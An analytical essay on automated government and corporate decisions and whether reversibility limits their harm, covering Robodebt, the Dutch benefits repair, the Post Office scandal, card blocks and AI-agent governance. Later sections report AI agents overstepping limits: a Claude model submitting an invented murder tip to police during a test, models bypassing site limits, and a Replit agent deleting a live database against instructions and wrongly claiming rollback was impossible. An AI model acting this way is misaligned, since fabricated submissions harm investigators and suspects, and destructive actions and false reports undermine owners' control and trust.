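### The deaths linked to Robodebt

The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme, while Information Age mentions two. The commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", but nobody has a reliable total. A suicide can have several causes, but in two cases family members named the scheme as a factor.

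The inquiry found that Alan Tudge, the minister then responsible, knew of those two deaths by July 2017, AAP News reports. The Royal Commission criticised him for not ordering a comprehensive review or considering whether the scheme should stop. Tudge has rejected the suggestion that he was indifferent to the deaths. The government continued averaging incomes for another 28 months.

A rule that suspends collection during an appeal would have protected people's money but not necessarily their health. A demand for thousands of dollars can frighten someone before the agency has collected any of it. People could live for years with a debt that the government eventually wrote off, and the accounts show no harm from those debts.

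### The Dutch repair operation

The Netherlands has tried what Holmes thought impractical, though for a smaller group. Its government pays at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim of the childcare benefits affair, and parents with larger losses can claim more.

The following figures come from the government's replies to the lower house of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They date from between December 2025 and March 2026.

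| Stage of the repair | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents with a decision after a full assessment | almost 70,000 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Parents turned down at a quick first check but recognised later | 14,805 |
| Objections still waiting for a decision | 8,703 |
| Court orders to decide by a certain date | 17,937 |
| Court deadlines missed | 14,083 |

The first check had therefore wrongly turned down about a third of the parents who eventually qualified. The repair operation also makes decisions on a mass scale, and it has its own errors and appeals. It missed 79% of the deadlines set by courts. An advisory committee takes 21 weeks on average to deal with an objection, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, plus one six-week extension.

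By the end of 2025, the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, or roughly €158,000 for each recognised parent. The average parent had received €40,400 after the full assessment. Overhead accounts for only part of the gap, because the operation also helps children, former partners and surviving relatives, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), and it deals with debts. Still, the total cost is far larger than the basic compensation. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

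The slowest part is working out what else parents lost, such as their health. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for this additional compensation and 3,300 had received an outcome. Parents can enter their losses on a government website and may get an offer within about a month. They can also tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which uses it to work out an amount, but this takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation. They may expect more money there or want somebody to listen.

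In September 2026, SGH was finishing about 300 claims a month and needed to finish at least 675. Parents were waiting 180 days for it to start on their claim, according to a parliamentary question by Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*. The government aims to finish the financial repair by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that target. Another year would cost about €200 million. Local councils will continue supporting families until 2030.

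The minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, is a former legal adviser. In 2017 she recommended compensating one group of parents, but the benefits office ignored her recommendation. In October 2026, she said parents felt that their lives had been on hold for years. Members of parliament had earlier asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, and the government answered that it couldn't give a number.

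### Children in care

Some of the affected families also lost their children to foster care or children's homes. Statistics Netherlands counted 59,805 children in affected families, of whom 1,675 were placed in care between 2015 and 2021, according to a ministerial letter in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen. At the end of 2021, 555 of them were still in care. A later count, reported by the local broadcaster Haarlem105, included more families and found almost 2,100 placements among some 68,000 children, or about 3%. In that count, 645 of the children placed in care had not returned to their parents.

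These figures count every recorded placement in these families, whatever the reason, so they don't show how many children went into care because of the benefits office's demands. They also leave out some placements. According to a further letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, Statistics Netherlands has no such data from before 2015 and no reliable data on placements that parents formally agreed to, including those they agreed to under pressure from the authorities.

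Statistics Netherlands also studied whether the affair had made child protection orders more likely. It found that affected families often had such orders, but found no evidence that the affair had led to extra ones, according to the Officiële bekendmakingen. One possible explanation is that the benefits office disproportionately pursued families who already had other problems. The study could include only parents with a completed assessment and a known start date for the trouble. In January 2023, Statistics Netherlands corrected three headings in its publications on the study, according to an addendum from Inspectie JenV, the justice inspectorate.

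The study is a good reason not to quote 2,100 as the number of children taken away because of the affair. It doesn't rule out that a debt was the deciding factor in some families, since a few dozen cases might not show up in an average over thousands. The government has accepted responsibility for helping these children either way. Its letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes an accumulation of government interventions that began with the wrongful demands. If a debt contributed to a placement, refunding the money can't return the years the parents and child spent apart.

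### Redress after the Post Office scandal

Britain's Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its Horizon software reported. The stakes were far higher than in most benefit decisions. A court can quash a conviction, but the person may already have spent time in prison.

Prosecutions explain only part of the harm, however. More than 10,000 people are seeking redress, roughly ten times as many as the Post Office prosecuted, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. Most of them must have suffered in other ways, such as repaying money they didn't owe or losing their branch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that the Post Office held some people liable for only a small amount.

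Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal, another 59 had contemplated suicide, and ten had attempted it (The Spectator Australia, *Will anyone be held to account for the Post Office scandal?*, 2025).

Redress came too late for others. Some branch managers have died since the inquiry began, and a "significant percentage" of them had not received full and fair redress, according to The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025). Any money still owed may go to their families, but the managers the Post Office wronged will never have the use of it.

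Williams blamed some of the problems on the "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" of the Post Office and its legal advisers. An organisation that has to pay for its own mistakes has a reason to dispute each claim, and a claimant who can't afford a lawyer may settle for too little. STV News' *At least 13 postmasters may have taken their own lives* reports that Williams recommended that the government pay for legal advice, compensate close relatives and create a public body to run redress schemes. Such a body would have helped in the Netherlands too, where the government had to build much of its repair operation while thousands of parents waited.

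### When getting the money back is enough

Many wrong decisions cause little lasting harm once somebody reverses them. After HMRC wrongly suspended child benefit in 2025, it restored most payments within weeks or a few months, and by the last count had paid compensation to only 51 people. Michigan's unemployment agency often reversed fraud findings before collecting any money, though the people accused may have worried.

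Even in the Dutch affair, some parents probably received more in compensation than they had lost. About 60% of recognised parents received the €30,000 minimum after their full assessment, and another 3,337 accepted the minimum and declined the assessment. Fewer than half of recognised parents had applied for additional compensation by March 2026, although many still could. When members of parliament asked how often the compensation exceeded the actual damage, the government gave the amounts it had paid but had no figure for the damage.

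None of this proves the harm was small. A parent may decline a further assessment because the €30,000 covers everything, or because she can't face several more years of forms. HMRC's compensation figure may also understate the harm, because people who paid overdraft fees while they waited may not have known they could claim them back.

The inquiry reports have the opposite bias. The first volume on Horizon concentrates on the people who suffered most and includes 17 case studies, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025). These cases can show how bad the harm could get, but not how often a wrong demand did lasting damage. To measure that, somebody would have to follow a random sample of people after a reversal and compare those who had waited two weeks for it with those who had waited a year.

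A low share of serious cases would also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an agency wrongly withholds 500 dollars from 10,000 people and repays all of them after two months. For 9,900 of them, the delay costs 20 dollars in interest and phone calls. The other 100 lose their homes, at a cost of 20,000 dollars each. (These figures are invented.) The total harm that remains is then:

(9,900 × 20) + (100 × 20,000) = 2,198,000 dollars

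One percent of the people affected bear 91% of the harm. The agency could truthfully report that it had reversed every wrong decision within two months and that the other 99% had lost almost nothing.

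## Where does reversibility work as a guide?

Banks are usually wrong when they block a card payment as suspected fraud, but most customers lose very little. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge et al., 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. An 80% error rate would cause a scandal at a benefits office, but banks can tolerate it because many of them text the customer at once to ask whether she made the purchase, and she can pay again after replying yes.

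### Card blocks and spam folders

Spam filters also make huge numbers of decisions that nobody checks first. The table shows the five steps from error to repair for a wrongly blocked card and a wrongly filtered email.

| Step | Card payment blocked | Wanted email filtered as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the payment fails and a text arrives | only if the recipient opens the spam folder |
| Understanding | the text names the shop and the amount | the recipient can read the message |
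| Contesting | a one-word reply | one click |
| Overturning | the bank accepts the customer's answer | the program moves the message to the inbox |
| Putting things right | she pays again | the message arrives late |

The fourth step is the most unusual. The customer knows better than anyone at the bank whether she bought the shoes, so the bank takes her word for it. People with a Robodebt notice often knew just as well that they had declared their wages correctly, but the department wanted payslips from up to five years earlier.

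The bank also loses money from both kinds of mistake. If it blocks a valid payment, it loses the fee and perhaps the customer, who may have another card. If it lets a fraud through, it often has to cover the loss, since US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to 50 dollars. Wedge and colleagues tested a new model on 1.85 million transactions from a large multinational bank. It produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system, a reduction they valued at 190,000 euros. By contrast, a benefits agency that reduced its wrongful cuts by the same proportion would spend more on benefits.

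How much a wrong block may cost the customer is easy to work out. Suppose a bank flags 100 payments, 20 of them are fraudulent, and stopping each fraud saves 200 dollars. (Only the one-in-five ratio is real.) The blocks save 4,000 dollars and inconvenience 80 honest customers, so they are worthwhile as long as:

average cost of a wrong block < 4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 dollars

The time it takes to answer a text is worth far less than that. If each customer instead had to spend 150 dollars' worth of time and worry on an appeal, the same blocks would do 12,000 dollars of harm to save 4,000, even though the software would be just as accurate.

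Some customers don't get the benefit of this, such as a traveller whose phone doesn't work abroad. Banks also make decisions that look similar but have no such remedy. If a British bank has reported a customer for suspected money laundering, telling her can be a criminal offence, so it may give no reason when it freezes the account that her wages and rent go through. The bank can unfreeze the account as easily as it can unblock a card, but she can't respond to a suspicion she hasn't been told about.

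Spam filters make far fewer mistakes. In 2015, Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail landed in Gmail's spam folder. At that rate, someone who gets 10,000 wanted emails a year would have fewer than five sent to spam. The true figure could be higher, because Google can't easily learn about wanted messages that nobody moves out of spam. Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, so a job offer in the spam folder can be recovered for a month, though the offer may expire sooner.

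The sender is in a worse position than the recipient, since nobody tells her that the message went to spam and she can't check the recipient's spam folder. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues (2022) signed up test accounts for campaign emails in the 2020 US election and found that Gmail marked 59.3% more emails from right-wing candidates as spam than from left-wing ones, while Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way. They couldn't tell how many of these emails a real subscriber would have wanted, but a candidate could hardly have discovered the difference from their own outbox.

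### Software that can only approve

Another way to limit the damage is to let software approve people but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department has sorted visitor visa applications this way since 2018. It began with applicants from China and India, and since January 2022 it has included everyone applying from abroad. The software uses rules derived partly from officers' past decisions. It can find the most routine applicants eligible, and an officer then checks whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars them from entering. Officers fully assess all other applications. The department says the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and its published impact assessment rates the system at level II of four impact levels.

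The people it approves don't need any of the five steps to work, because nothing bad has happened to them. They may also get an answer sooner. In 2022, the department reported that it was assessing the eligibility of routine applicants 87% faster, but that figure covers only one stage of the process and doesn't show whether the approvals were right.

The people the software doesn't approve are harder to protect. *Bots at the Gate* (2018), by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, warned that automation in Canadian immigration could reproduce existing discrimination, and called for a freeze on new systems until the government had a binding standard for them. If officers used to refuse too many genuine visitors from one country, rules learned from those decisions will send similar applicants to the slower group. An applicant placed there by mistake may never find out, because she hasn't been refused. An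 officer who sees only applications the software didn't approve may also start to expect something wrong with them. If the officer refuses her, she can't appeal on the merits, but she can apply again or ask the Federal Court to review whether the decision was lawful.

Whether the slower group waits longer than before depends on what the department does with the time it saves. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply each month. The 600 routine applications take an officer ten minutes each and the 400 difficult ones take an hour each, or 500 hours in total. Once software approves the routine ones, 400 hours of work remain. If the department keeps all its officers, everyone gets a faster answer. If it cuts their hours by 60% because software now handles 60% of the applications, it has only 200 officer hours for those 400 hours of work, and 200 difficult applications join the backlog every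 month.

American health insurers are moving in a similar direction. In June 2025, many of them promised that by 2027 they would give an immediate answer to at least 80% of the electronic requests they approve, and said medical professionals would continue to review refusals made on clinical grounds. California already requires a licensed clinician to make such refusals. Having a human review refusals is sensible, provided the reviewer reads the file and doesn't sign off refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

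Nobody appeals against a wrong approval, so the agency has to find the mistake itself. A Dutch parent who received childcare benefit in advance and got a demand for 9,000 euros two years later would have been better off with a slow, careful decision at the start. Automating approvals but not refusals therefore protects recipients only if approvals are final or the agency corrects mistakes before they have spent the money.

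### Rules for AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. Guidance for them relies on reversibility more openly than most rules for public agencies do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's voluntary guide for organisations that use agents, treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one of several factors that determine how bad a mistake can be. An agent can move a meeting it scheduled on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer.

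IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It recommends the same for high-stakes actions and unusual behaviour, so an action may need approval even if someone can undo it. It also notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations to others, such as through a contract or a sale. For example, a company may be able to cancel an order in its system with one click, but the supplier can still expect to be paid.

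One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review it.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | password resets, access requests, status inquiries | acts once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
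| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | correcting data mappings, diagnosing failed connections | proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | security changes, releasing software to live systems | does not act |

This arrangement is better than most of the public systems discussed so far. The employee sees the proposed action before it happens and can object, and a reviewer audits some tier 1 cases biweekly, whether or not anyone complained. Dayos also bears the consequences of its own mistakes. It reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate.

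I would still question the first tier. According to the case study, errors there can be corrected "without any lasting damage" because every action is reversible. That is true if the agent wrongly refuses a password reset, since the employee will complain within minutes. But if it gives an impostor access to the payroll files, the impostor will confirm that the request was handled correctly. Both mistakes involve the same setting in the same system. Dayos can withdraw the impostor's access after the next audit, but that won't undo the damage if the impostor has already copied everyone's bank details.

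Developers build similar distinctions into their products. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Users can permanently approve a command within a project, although a suspicious variation of the command triggers a new request. They can also loosen the defaults for a low-risk project, such as a prototype with no access to live systems.

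One reason to have AI agents ask for approval less often is that human attention is limited. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

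IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take, to check whether they really read the requests. It also prefers technical limits to written instructions. Denying an agent permission to delete a database stops it from doing so even if it would ignore an instruction not to.

### How often do agents do something irreversible?

The best available estimate, from Anthropic, is that 0.8% of AI agents' actions are irreversible. It is based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or sending a message) made through Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. A Claude model classified each call in context, with an email to a customer as the example of an irreversible action. About 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a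 human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, a company could follow the reversibility rule by having a person approve all of those and still automate almost everything. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as one action. A task could consist of 99 harmless steps followed by a payment to the wrong person. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may open and edit dozens of files to fix a single fault, and agents that take many small steps count for more in the sample.

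Suppose that each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible. The chance that a task includes at least one such call would be:

1 − 0.992ⁿ, where *n* is the number of calls

That is 15% for a task with 20 calls and 55% for one with 100. Irreversible actions are surely not spread so evenly, since an agent whose job is sending emails will take many and a coding agent may take none. The real share of tasks could therefore be much lower, but Anthropic couldn't calculate it because it had no reliable way to link separate calls into one session.

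Looking at calls one at a time also misses damage that builds up over several steps. An agent's change to a figure in a spreadsheet is reversible, but if another program then uses the figure to pay 5,000 people, nobody can fully reverse the effects. A classifier that examines only the first call would miss them. Anthropic also often couldn't tell whether an action was real. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, which would make the 0.8% too high as a measure of real irreversible actions.

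The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, covers one company's models and contains few agents in areas such as finance. I expect the share to rise as agents take over more customer service and purchasing, which consist largely of messages and payments.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent invented information to the police during a company test. Anthropic had set it up to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form with a message that began "I may have information regarding this case", as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. The message claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the scene, but the page contained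 no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, and the rule about destructive actions didn't obviously cover it, because submitting a form destroys nothing. Singapore's framework would have covered it, at least on paper, because it lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that need a person's approval.

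The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several kinds of behaviour whose known cases had "minimal real-world impact". A defender of the reversibility rule can fairly count the case as a success, because the action looked minor and the police could delete the tip when it went wrong.

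However, nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and, by most accounts, told the police on 7 October, though the company's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. The spam filter had kept the tip from detectives, which also made it less likely that anyone would ask where it came from.

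The repair was therefore easy, but the first step took more than two months. The harm stayed small because a filter that Anthropic didn't control happened to catch the message. If the tip had reached a detective in July, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned a person who lived on the street the model named. Deleting the tip in late September wouldn't have given anyone those days back. The victim's family and anyone under suspicion couldn't have contested the tip, because they wouldn't have known a machine had written it.

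Besides the fake tip, Anthropic's models filed visa forms during tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It also built tools that blocked all the known cases in tests. Both measures stop an action before it happens. Anthropic could have promised to find and withdraw false submissions faster, but it evidently didn't want to depend on that.

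### What a rollback leaves behind

Software engineers have good tools for undoing changes. A version control system stores every earlier state of a program's code, and a database snapshot lets a company restore its records as they were at a given moment. These tools work very well as long as a mistake stays inside the system that made the copy.

Rollbacks can rescue people from large mistakes. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Somebody who believed the agent might have given up, so it is unwise to rely on an agent's output to determine what can be undone.

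Restoring a database is harder once other people have used it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed this problem in the paper *Sagas* (1987) by proposing to split long-running database operations into steps, each paired with a compensating step. For example, a program that has booked a seat can cancel the booking if a later step fails. They pointed out that this doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. While the program held the seat, another passenger may have seen that the flight was full and taken the train.

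Suppose an agent at the benefits agency wrongly lowers the cleaner's payment rate at two o'clock, and an official restores the old rate at four. If the agency sends payments at six, she never knows anything happened. If it sends them at three, the official's correction fixes the database, but she is still 40 dollars short. The agency then has to make a second payment, which compensates for the mistake but doesn't undo it.

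IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to orders for too much or too little stock. Correcting the figure a minute later prevents the orders, but after a week the company already has a warehouse full of goods, or empty shelves and lost customers. Agents shorten the time available for correction, because the next program may act on a wrong figure within seconds, while a human colleague might have waited a few hours.

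A company can sometimes lengthen the window for reversing an agent's action by delaying the action. Gmail's "undo send" feature works this way, holding a message for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. A company could hold its agents' outgoing emails and payments for an hour, so that any mistakes in them would be fully reversible during that time. But the delay only helps if somebody checks the queue within the hour, and it makes customers wait longer for refunds.

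## What would a better test ask?

The reversibility rule relies on people to notice a mistake and ask for a correction. A better test would ask what happens to wrong decisions that nobody contests, and how much harm they do in total. Reformers have proposed six main changes, and each has a drawback.

### Checking decisions at random

An agency can recheck a random sample of uncontested decisions, so that finding mistakes doesn't depend on the people affected noticing them. This is cheap because a large programme hardly needs a bigger sample than a small one. If checkers redo 300 decisions properly and find no mistakes, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its uncontested decisions are wrong, whether it made ten thousand or ten million. At two hours a case and 50 dollars an hour, rechecking 300 decisions costs 30,000 dollars.

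The sample can still miss a fault that affects a small group. If a bad rule spoils one decision in 200, the sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of those decisions. In a programme of ten million decisions, the same rule would harm 50,000 people. It therefore makes sense to check extra cases from groups with unusual records, such as the Northern Irish families in HMRC's child benefit pilot.

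American states already check a random sample of food stamp cases every month, including some in which they refused or ended benefits. States with high error rates can owe the federal government money, so they have a reason to find fewer errors. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their checks. Federal officials were already rechecking some of the cases, so an outside auditor probably needs to see the cases before the agency does.

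### Holding off until the dispute is over

Suspending a decision while someone challenges it limits the harm they suffer during the wait. Under recommendation 18.1 of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, staff at Services Australia, the benefits agency, would not start or continue collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. A government that wanted to keep collecting could therefore pass such a law.

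If the agency waits six months for a review before collecting a 2,000-dollar debt, it loses about 40 dollars at 4% interest. A household that has to take out short-term loans to pay the debt could lose far more. The main objection to waiting is that people with no case will appeal to gain time. If 10,000 of them did, the agency would lose 400,000 dollars in interest, plus the cost of the reviews and any money it could no longer collect.

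The American food stamp programme deals with this by continuing benefits for people who request a hearing in time, and reclaiming the money if they lose. The risk of having to repay discourages some weak appeals, but may also discourage the cleaner whose wage the software counted twice, because she can't be sure of winning.

An agency also has to build the pause into its software. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Suspensive effect also doesn't help people who never appeal. HMRC now gives parents a chance to reply before it suspends their child benefit, which protects those who reply.

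### Making the agency prove its case

Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debts the agency claimed they owed. If the agency had to prove a debt instead, it would have to get the payslips itself, and a person who had lost theirs could still win. This would help people at the contesting and overturning steps.

It would also change who loses when the sums are small. If it costs an agency 200 dollars to obtain someone's pay records, the agency will drop most suspected debts below that amount, and the government will lose some money that people really owed. Under the opposite rule, many people would pay those suspected debts because an appeal is too much trouble.

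That cost has fallen in Australia. Most employers now report wages through Single Touch Payroll, which Services Australia uses to fill in recipients' income reports, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission.

Anti-fraud officials can fairly object that some facts leave no records. The recipient may be the only one who knows about cash wages or whether a partner has moved in. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to prove whatever employers and banks can confirm, and for the recipient to answer questions about the rest.

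### Starting small

An agency that starts slowly, as HMRC did when it resumed its child benefit checks, can work out its weekly limit from three numbers:

weekly limit = tolerable number of wrong decisions ÷ (weeks needed to detect a fault × worst plausible error rate)

If an organization can tolerate 200 wrong decisions, needs eight weeks to detect a fault and thinks the error rate could reach 40%, it should start with about 62 decisions a week.

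Landau and colleagues recommend pilots with real data before a launch, and say nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system. They also want agencies to keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the software, though they admit that deciding to stop is very hard after spending a lot on it. HMRC ran a pilot and still went wrong, partly because it moved the payroll check between the pilot and the full launch, and a pilot is good evidence only about the system tested.

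The main drawback of a slow launch is that it keeps eligible applicants waiting, and an agency with a backlog would object to that. This is a good reason to limit only the software's refusals and penalties, and to let it approve as many people as it can.

Australia had a chance to use such a limit in October 2026. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department was about to resume some of its most severe automated penalties for people on benefits. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The department said it was making IT changes and improving guidance and training, but advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. An error rate from a few hundred test cases would be better evidence than a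 promise of training.

### Paying everyone after one person wins

Under a duty of automatic correction, an agency that loses an appeal because of a faulty rule would have to find everyone else the rule affected and correct their cases too. This would make up for the lack of appeals, which is why most errors go uncorrected. HMRC's plan to repay 3.2 million pensioners about £6 each shows that an agency can do this for sums nobody would appeal over, at least for years in which it kept the data.

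Finance ministries have an obvious reason to object. In British benefits law, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 even works the other way. If a test case shows that officials misread the law, other claimants generally can't use the ruling to get money for the period before it. The rule protects the budget from large unexpected bills, but it also lets the government keep most of what it saved by misreading the law.

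A second objection is that the first tribunal may be wrong, and automatic correction would spread its mistake to all similar cases. The agency could therefore have a fixed period, perhaps three months, to either apply the ruling to those cases or appeal to a higher court.

If losing meant automatic repayment, agencies would have even more reason than during Robodebt to settle with anyone likely to win. So the duty to repay would have to apply when an agency concedes a case as well as when it loses one.

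### Adding up the harm

The sixth proposal is to judge the whole programme instead of a single decision:

total harm = number of decisions × share that are wrong × average loss, including losses that a refund doesn't cover

This would prevent an agency from calling a programme low-stakes because each person loses only 40 dollars. But a national programme will always do more total harm than a village one, so the total is useful only when compared with the harm officials would do in the same number of cases and the harm of making people wait. The agency also has to estimate the error rate before the launch, when it has every reason to be optimistic. A pilot and random checks would measure the actual rate.

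### What Australia promised and delivered

In November 2023, the Australian government accepted all eight of the Royal Commission recommendations most directly relevant to these problems. The table shows what happened to them next.

| Recommendation | Content | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language information and rules open to expert scrutiny | framework unfinished |
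| 17.2 | consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | not in place in September 2026 |
| 18.1 | don't collect a debt during a dispute, unless a law expressly allows it | the 2023 response promised fairer debt recovery, but no specific halt |
| 20.1, 20.3 | identify important tribunal rulings and show them to senior officials | the two departments were revising their joint procedure in 2023 |
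| 20.2 | train the agency's lawyers to respect tribunal rulings | training promised in 2023 |
| 20.4 | publish important first-level rulings on benefits | required by the 2024 law that created the new tribunal |
| 20.5 | bring back the Administrative Review Council | re-established by the same law |

Recommendation 20.4 fixes a real problem, because Robodebt recipients could not cite rulings they had no way to read. But none of recommendations 20.1 to 20.5 requires automatic correction, so even if the government delivered all five, an agency could still lose a case, show the ruling to its senior officials and continue to apply its own view to everyone else.

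The wording of 17.1 and 17.2 also made them easy to accept. Under both, the government should "consider" a reform, and it replied that it would. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), and received more than 40 submissions. In May 2026, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) was still using that feedback to develop the framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government then made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to lead it.

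Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to carry out both recommendations. In her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she promises human override for high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent, but objects that the government's promised fix for aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results in that one programme.

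People may not be able to find out that software made a decision about them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that none had published a policy on how it does so. Four said that they automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they did, and ten did not mention it. Some of the 19 that didn't confirm it may not automate decisions, and the OAIC didn't ask them. But it found outside evidence that two of the 19 probably did.

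One improvement takes effect on 10 December 2026, when agencies' privacy policies will have to include information about decisions that affect people's rights or interests and are made wholly or substantially by software. The Attorney-General's Department has reservations about going much further, and warned the OAIC that publishing technical details or algorithms could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. The worry about fraud is reasonable for a system that selects people for investigation, because people could learn how to avoid being selected. It is much weaker for a formula that calculates a debt, because people need to know the formula to check the result.

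### Citron: due process for software

The American law professor Danielle Citron set out the best-known plan for repairing the appeals process in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally gave people notice and a hearing when they faced an individual decision, and let the public comment on a general rule before it took effect. Citron argued that software bypasses both protections. When programmers mistranslate law into code, they create a new rule that nobody has debated, and the software applies it to individuals without a proper hearing.

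Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had introduced more than 900 incorrect rules. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in the law.

Citron proposed changes at both levels. For individuals, the software should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can explain the result in a letter. Hearing officers should learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on the computer. For the system as a whole, agencies should publish their code, test it and let the public comment on new rules. They should not automate decisions that need discretion.

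She also argued that courts weighing the cost of a hearing should count the benefit to people outside the case. Paying an expert to examine software looks extravagant if only one person benefits, but if the expert finds a fault that affects thousands of people, they all gain.

An audit trail would have helped the first Robodebt student, whose letter could have shown 500 dollars of income in fortnights when the student hadn't worked. Landau and colleagues recommend a newer kind of audit trail, in which agencies keep records of each version of their software so they can reproduce an old decision exactly. However, better letters and hearings mostly help people who open the letter and appeal. Citron's testing and public comment would do more to help everyone else.

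### Huq: a right to a good machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, would put much less weight on individual appeals. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues for a right to a "well-calibrated instrument" rather than a right to a human decision. People could complain that a system makes too many mistakes, distributes them unfairly or is worse than the best available technology. Huq thinks regulators should enforce this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of a system's faults.

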